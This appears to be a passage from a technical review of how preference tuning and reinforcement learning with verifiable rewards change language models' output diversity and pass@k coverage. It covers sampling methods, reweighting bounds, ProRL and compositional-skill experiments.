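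The result depended on the task. Real narrowing made up 83% of the loss in following precise instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. Lake and colleagues are right about some tasks and not others. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) uses a different measure, counting variety only among outputs that are good enough to use, and finds more of it in preference-tuned models than in base or SFT models. A base model might write 4 good answers out of 16, all different, while a tuned model writes 16 good answers of 8 kinds. The tuned model then offers twice as many kinds of good answer, even though its good answers are more alike.

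Over 15 tasks, the two fully tuned versions of Olmo 3 kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety, while versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93%. Further training reversed some of the loss. One SFT model, trained on broader data starting from another SFT model that had already lost much of its variety, recovered a median of 40% of what was missing. Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem. Their experiment supports only a weaker claim, because they sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and the main change they tried was suppressing written reasoning.

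### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recovers some variety with a prompt that asks the model to write several jokes or stories and give each a probability, instead of asking for one many times. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly.

They trace the loss to typicality bias, a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. The formula for ideal preference tuning shows what such a bias would do. If raters add a bonus of $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to an answer's true reward $r$, with $\alpha$ now the strength of the bias, the optimum becomes

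$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the change is equivalent to sampling at a temperature below 1. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 5, so a joke that was twice as likely as another becomes 32 times as likely. This part of the change could in principle be undone, but only by applying a temperature to whole answers, which ordinary software does not offer.

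The method may work about as well without the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with asking for all the answers in one response. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87% when it also gave probabilities. For an 8B Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

Asking for a list produces variety because each new item comes after the earlier ones, and the request makes repetition inappropriate. The success of such prompts shows that the tuned model's parameters still hold many alternatives. The prompts don't change the probabilities the model gives when someone asks for a single answer. Their success also doesn't show that the model retains its base model's probabilities, because these experiments compare the results with a stated target, a survey or a count of different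 answers. *PRISM* (2026) similarly notes that when a method adds variety at the time of use, the variety comes from the prompt, the sampling procedure or an outside evaluator.

Yang's dissertation gets variety directly from the base model. Its method, BACO, generates some tokens with the base model and others with the chat model, and balances variety and quality better than either model does alone at any temperature. But BACO has to keep the base model running, so it replaces the lost probabilities without recovering them from the chat model.

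A simple inverse can therefore correct much of a chat model's overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, and it could restore variety wherever tuning has sharpened the choices without reordering them. It cannot restore the base model's ranking of next words in ordinary text, and no single temperature works for both the model's own writing and other people's. The evidence against fixed token weights is less complete, because none of these experiments fitted such weights to a chat model and measured how much of the base model's predictions this recovered.

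## Answers the base model almost never gives

Reweighting starts from the base model's probabilities. *Sparse but Critical* found that RLVR mostly moves probability among tokens the base model already favours, so these probabilities are usually high enough to work with. But some correct answers are so rare that they would need enormous weights, and training may never sample them.

### What it costs to raise a rare answer

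Suppose the base model gives an answer a probability $p$, and we multiply this by $w$ and leave all other answers alone. After rescaling, the answer's probability is

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

If the base model gives an answer with probability $p$, raising that probability to one half requires weighting the answer by $(1-p)/p$ relative to the alternatives. At the optimum of preference tuning, an answer with reward $r$ gets a weight of $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, so the answer's reward must exceed that of the alternatives by $\beta\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. The answer normally has to be sampled before training can reward it, which takes $1/p$ attempts on average.

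| Base probability | Weight needed | Reward gap needed | Average attempts to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 2.2β | 10 |
| 1% | 99 | 4.6β | 100 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 6.9β | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 13.8β | 1,000,000 |

Reweighting can multiply an answer's odds by at most $R$, the largest possible ratio between two weights. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, $R=e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. A $\beta$ of 0.1 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to at most 2.2%, while a $\beta$ of 0.05 can raise it to 99.8%. Without a KL penalty, there is no bound.

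The search is usually the harder part, because the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to $1/p$, while the reward gap grows only with its logarithm. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct answers are too improbable to appear in a realistic number of samples, even though softmax gives every finite answer some probability. The chance of finding an answer with probability $p$ at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a million, a million attempts have a 63% chance of finding the answer, and a group of eight has a 0.0008% chance.

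The other groups contain only failures, which give GRPO nothing to compare. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that the problems that most need a new approach therefore contribute the least to training.

This reasoning treats each problem separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on easier problems can make a rare answer more likely before it has ever been sampled.

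### Pass@k

Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, to measure what a model can solve. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@10 of 40% and a pass@100 of 99.4%.

The ranking of two models by average pass@k can reverse as k grows. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of attempts, while a trained version always solves six of them and never solves the other four. The trained version leads 60% to 5% with one attempt per problem but trails 60% to 99.4% with 100.

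To reduce noise, researchers usually draw $n$ samples, with $n\ge k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two of ten samples are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A score of zero never proves that the model can't solve a problem. A model that fails on all 256 samples could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

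### Base models catch up with more attempts

Most pass@k comparisons concern RLVR on open models with at most 32 billion parameters. They are not evidence about preference tuning, and they do not establish an upper limit on what current frontier systems can do. Those systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, and their base models are not public.

The best-known comparison comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models from 7B to 32B with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR directly from the base. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from each model, using the same prompt for both versions. The trained models led with one attempt ($k=1$), but the base models caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts.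 On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$.

The base version of Qwen2.5 7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The trend was the same on code and visual problems, although most of those comparisons started from instruction-tuned models.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves and followed one GRPO run on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Figures are percentages.

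| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They conclude that the base model limits what its RLVR version can do, but their own results are mixed. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and one of them, Reinforce++, was also about half a point ahead on Omni-MATH. The evidence for the decline shown in the table is clearer than the evidence that base models do better in general.

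Temperature explains only part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as uncertain as the base model's, and its coverage was still lower at large $k$. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's reasoning beat its base model at every $k$, so examples from a stronger model can add coverage that RLVR did not.

Many of the problems that RLVR "fixes" were not very hard for the base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5B model got wrong with greedy decoding and right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved them on 23.5% of sampled attempts, and solved each one at least once in 64 attempts.

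### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid solutions for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. The base model also had an advantage on code, which is a better test because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

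Guessing therefore does not explain the whole effect, but it probably favours base models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that Qwen3 4B gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts at an AIME problem before reinforcement learning, and 8.0 after it. More distinct answers mean more chances to hit the right number by accident. The manual checks also cover only a few AIME problems, and lucky guesses are a greater risk in studies that allow thousands of attempts.

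### Power sampling

If RLVR mostly makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to sample whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their base probability. Sharpening this way can make the less likely of two opening tokens the more likely one, which lowering the temperature can't do.

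The algorithm can only approximate this. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then the algorithm picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything after it. The algorithm keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is under the base model, correcting for how likely the model was to propose each one. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. No step uses a reward or a correct answer.

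The table compares the results with GRPO training on competition mathematics. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and the figures are percent correct with one final answer per problem.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
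| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain for Qwen2.5 Math 7B and 86% for Qwen2.5 7B. Lowering the temperature alone achieved 67% and 54%, respectively. For Qwen2.5 Math 7B, power sampling also beat GRPO at every $k$ above 1 on this test. The Phi results are less impressive than they look because Phi is a chat model and GRPO training had made it worse at programming, so the GRPO-trained version was easy to beat.

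Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A later method, *Power-SMC* (2026), reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

The gains were much smaller when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. Power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the reinforcement learning gain on MATH500 for three pairs of models. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues measured gains from sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Karan and Du's figures also fall, to 61% and 70%, when measured from low-temperature sampling.

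Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. For Qwen3 4B on the 2024 problems, accuracy was 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. The sampler may be part of the reason, since it left 22% of AIME responses without a final answer, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling, and ten rewrites per block may be too few for long solutions. The result is stronger evidence against this algorithm than against the idea that RLVR sharpens the distribution over whole answers.

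Zhang and colleagues also tried some simple changes to Qwen3 4B's outputs. Forcing every answer to begin with "Alright", as the trained model's answers do, raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. But adding a fixed amount to the logit of "Re", a prefix the trained model uses when it reflects on its work, did not help. Forcing "Wait", which the trained model uses often, at set points cut accuracy to 4.5%. The benefit evidently depends on where the word appears.

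### Longer training and problems with no early successes

ProRL, a 2025 training recipe, is the usual counterexample to Yue and colleagues' claim. It runs reinforcement learning for much longer than is typical and periodically replaces the reference model with the current one.

These resets loosen the bound on the weights. With a pass-or-fail reward and a $\beta$ of 0.2, one round of training can multiply an answer's odds by at most 148. Three rounds could multiply them by 3.3 million if each round reached its optimum and the next used the result as its reference. That would raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 77%, though training would still have to sample the answer first.

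Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, checked the ProRL models question by question. These models were trained from a 1.5B model that had already been fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's outputs, so it was not a true base model. Each model had at least 1,024 attempts per question, and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that rarely solves a question can easily solve it in one test and miss it in another, but chance alone would not produce so many more losses than gains.

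The results varied by task:

- On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model solved 96% of questions with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.
- On a puzzle about counting legs, it led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.
- On three other puzzles, it was still ahead at the largest number of attempts.

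In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence for new abilities. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by coloured patterns. They invented a programming syntax for it, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3 4B Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. Ordinary GRPO did not improve the model because every attempt received zero reward.

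The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. With this reward, the model produced a few complete solutions, though still less than 1% of the time. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, and for about 450 steps almost nothing changed. Then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

The original score of zero, from 12,800 failed attempts on 100 test puzzles, is compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 4,300. At the default of 768 attempts per step, the long plateau involved some 346,000 attempts, so even a rate of one in a thousand would have produced hundreds of correct programs. The final model is still a reweighted version of the first, as any model is, but nobody could have found the weights by sampling the first model a few hundred times.

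### Learning to combine skills

A model that can perform each of two operations may almost never use them together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with invented functions that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another might double each letter, so that "cab" becomes "bac" and then "bbaacc".

The model first learned the individual functions. Reinforcement learning on combinations of them then taught it to handle new combinations, including longer chains than any in the reinforcement learning data. The ability also transferred to a different task, as long as the model could already perform that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model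 to combine them. They also argue that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well.

A calculation suggests why combinations are easier to learn than other rare answers. Suppose a model applies each of two functions correctly 90% of the time but tries to chain them in only 1% of attempts. It succeeds in about 0.8% of attempts, so about 6% of groups of eight attempts contain a success to reward. If training makes the model chain the functions every time, the success rate rises to 81%. This could be called either a new skill or a rare behaviour made common.

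Later experiments mostly agree that the training problems must themselves require combination:

- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems joined in pairs and tested them on chains of three. Accuracy was 69% for a 4B model, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems, and 78% compared with 58% for a 30B model.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate data-structure skills did not reliably help with combined tasks, whereas training on combined tasks usually preserved or improved the separate skills.
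- *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on isolated mathematical skills but little reliable improvement on combinations. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations improved its models only if their earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, the models may have chained calculations too rarely for training to reinforce it.

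### What decides the outcome

How often the starting model succeeds explains much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled every stage of training and found real gains at pass@128 only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the reinforcement learning problems were difficult but not yet out of reach.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, add that a model can gain and lose abilities at the same time. They pre-trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, some far more common than others, then rewarded it for each correct label. Further training on common digits reduced pass@k. Training on rare digits raised it at first, but the classifier gradually forgot the common ones and pass@k fell again.

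They found a similar trade-off in language models. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did the most to extend what the model could solve, but prolonged training on them harmed performance on easy ones. The model has little to forget on unfamiliar puzzles, so the gains show up in pass@k. In mathematics, base models can already solve many problems with repeated attempts, and losses on those problems can hide the gains.

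Other measurements support this account of gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. A noticeable share became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but losses on other problems increasingly cancelled the gain. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems at risk are those the base model solves only occasionally. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so training rarely reinforces the correct solution while updates from other problems change the model. The paper proposes keeping the model close to the base on such problems and sharpening it on the rest.

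Training length affects coverage, but not in a consistent direction. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that coverage narrows early and expands with prolonged training. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on two benchmarks, where coverage rose at intermediate checkpoints and ended below its starting level. The model's state before reinforcement learning may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning from an unfinished base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that narrowing occurs when earlier fine-tuning has already trained the model on solutions to the same questions.

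Accuracy can rise without reducing coverage. Zhang and colleagues had the base model, Qwen3 4B, write AIME answers, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This kept most of the accuracy gain, as in the earlier swapping experiments, and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but the lead over the base model falls just short of significance.

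A little outside help can get a model to solve problems it never solves by itself. Cai and colleagues sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, then continued with GRPO. Across five models, most of them already post-trained, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher's solutions add outside information, the gain does not show that reinforcement learning alone would have found those answers.
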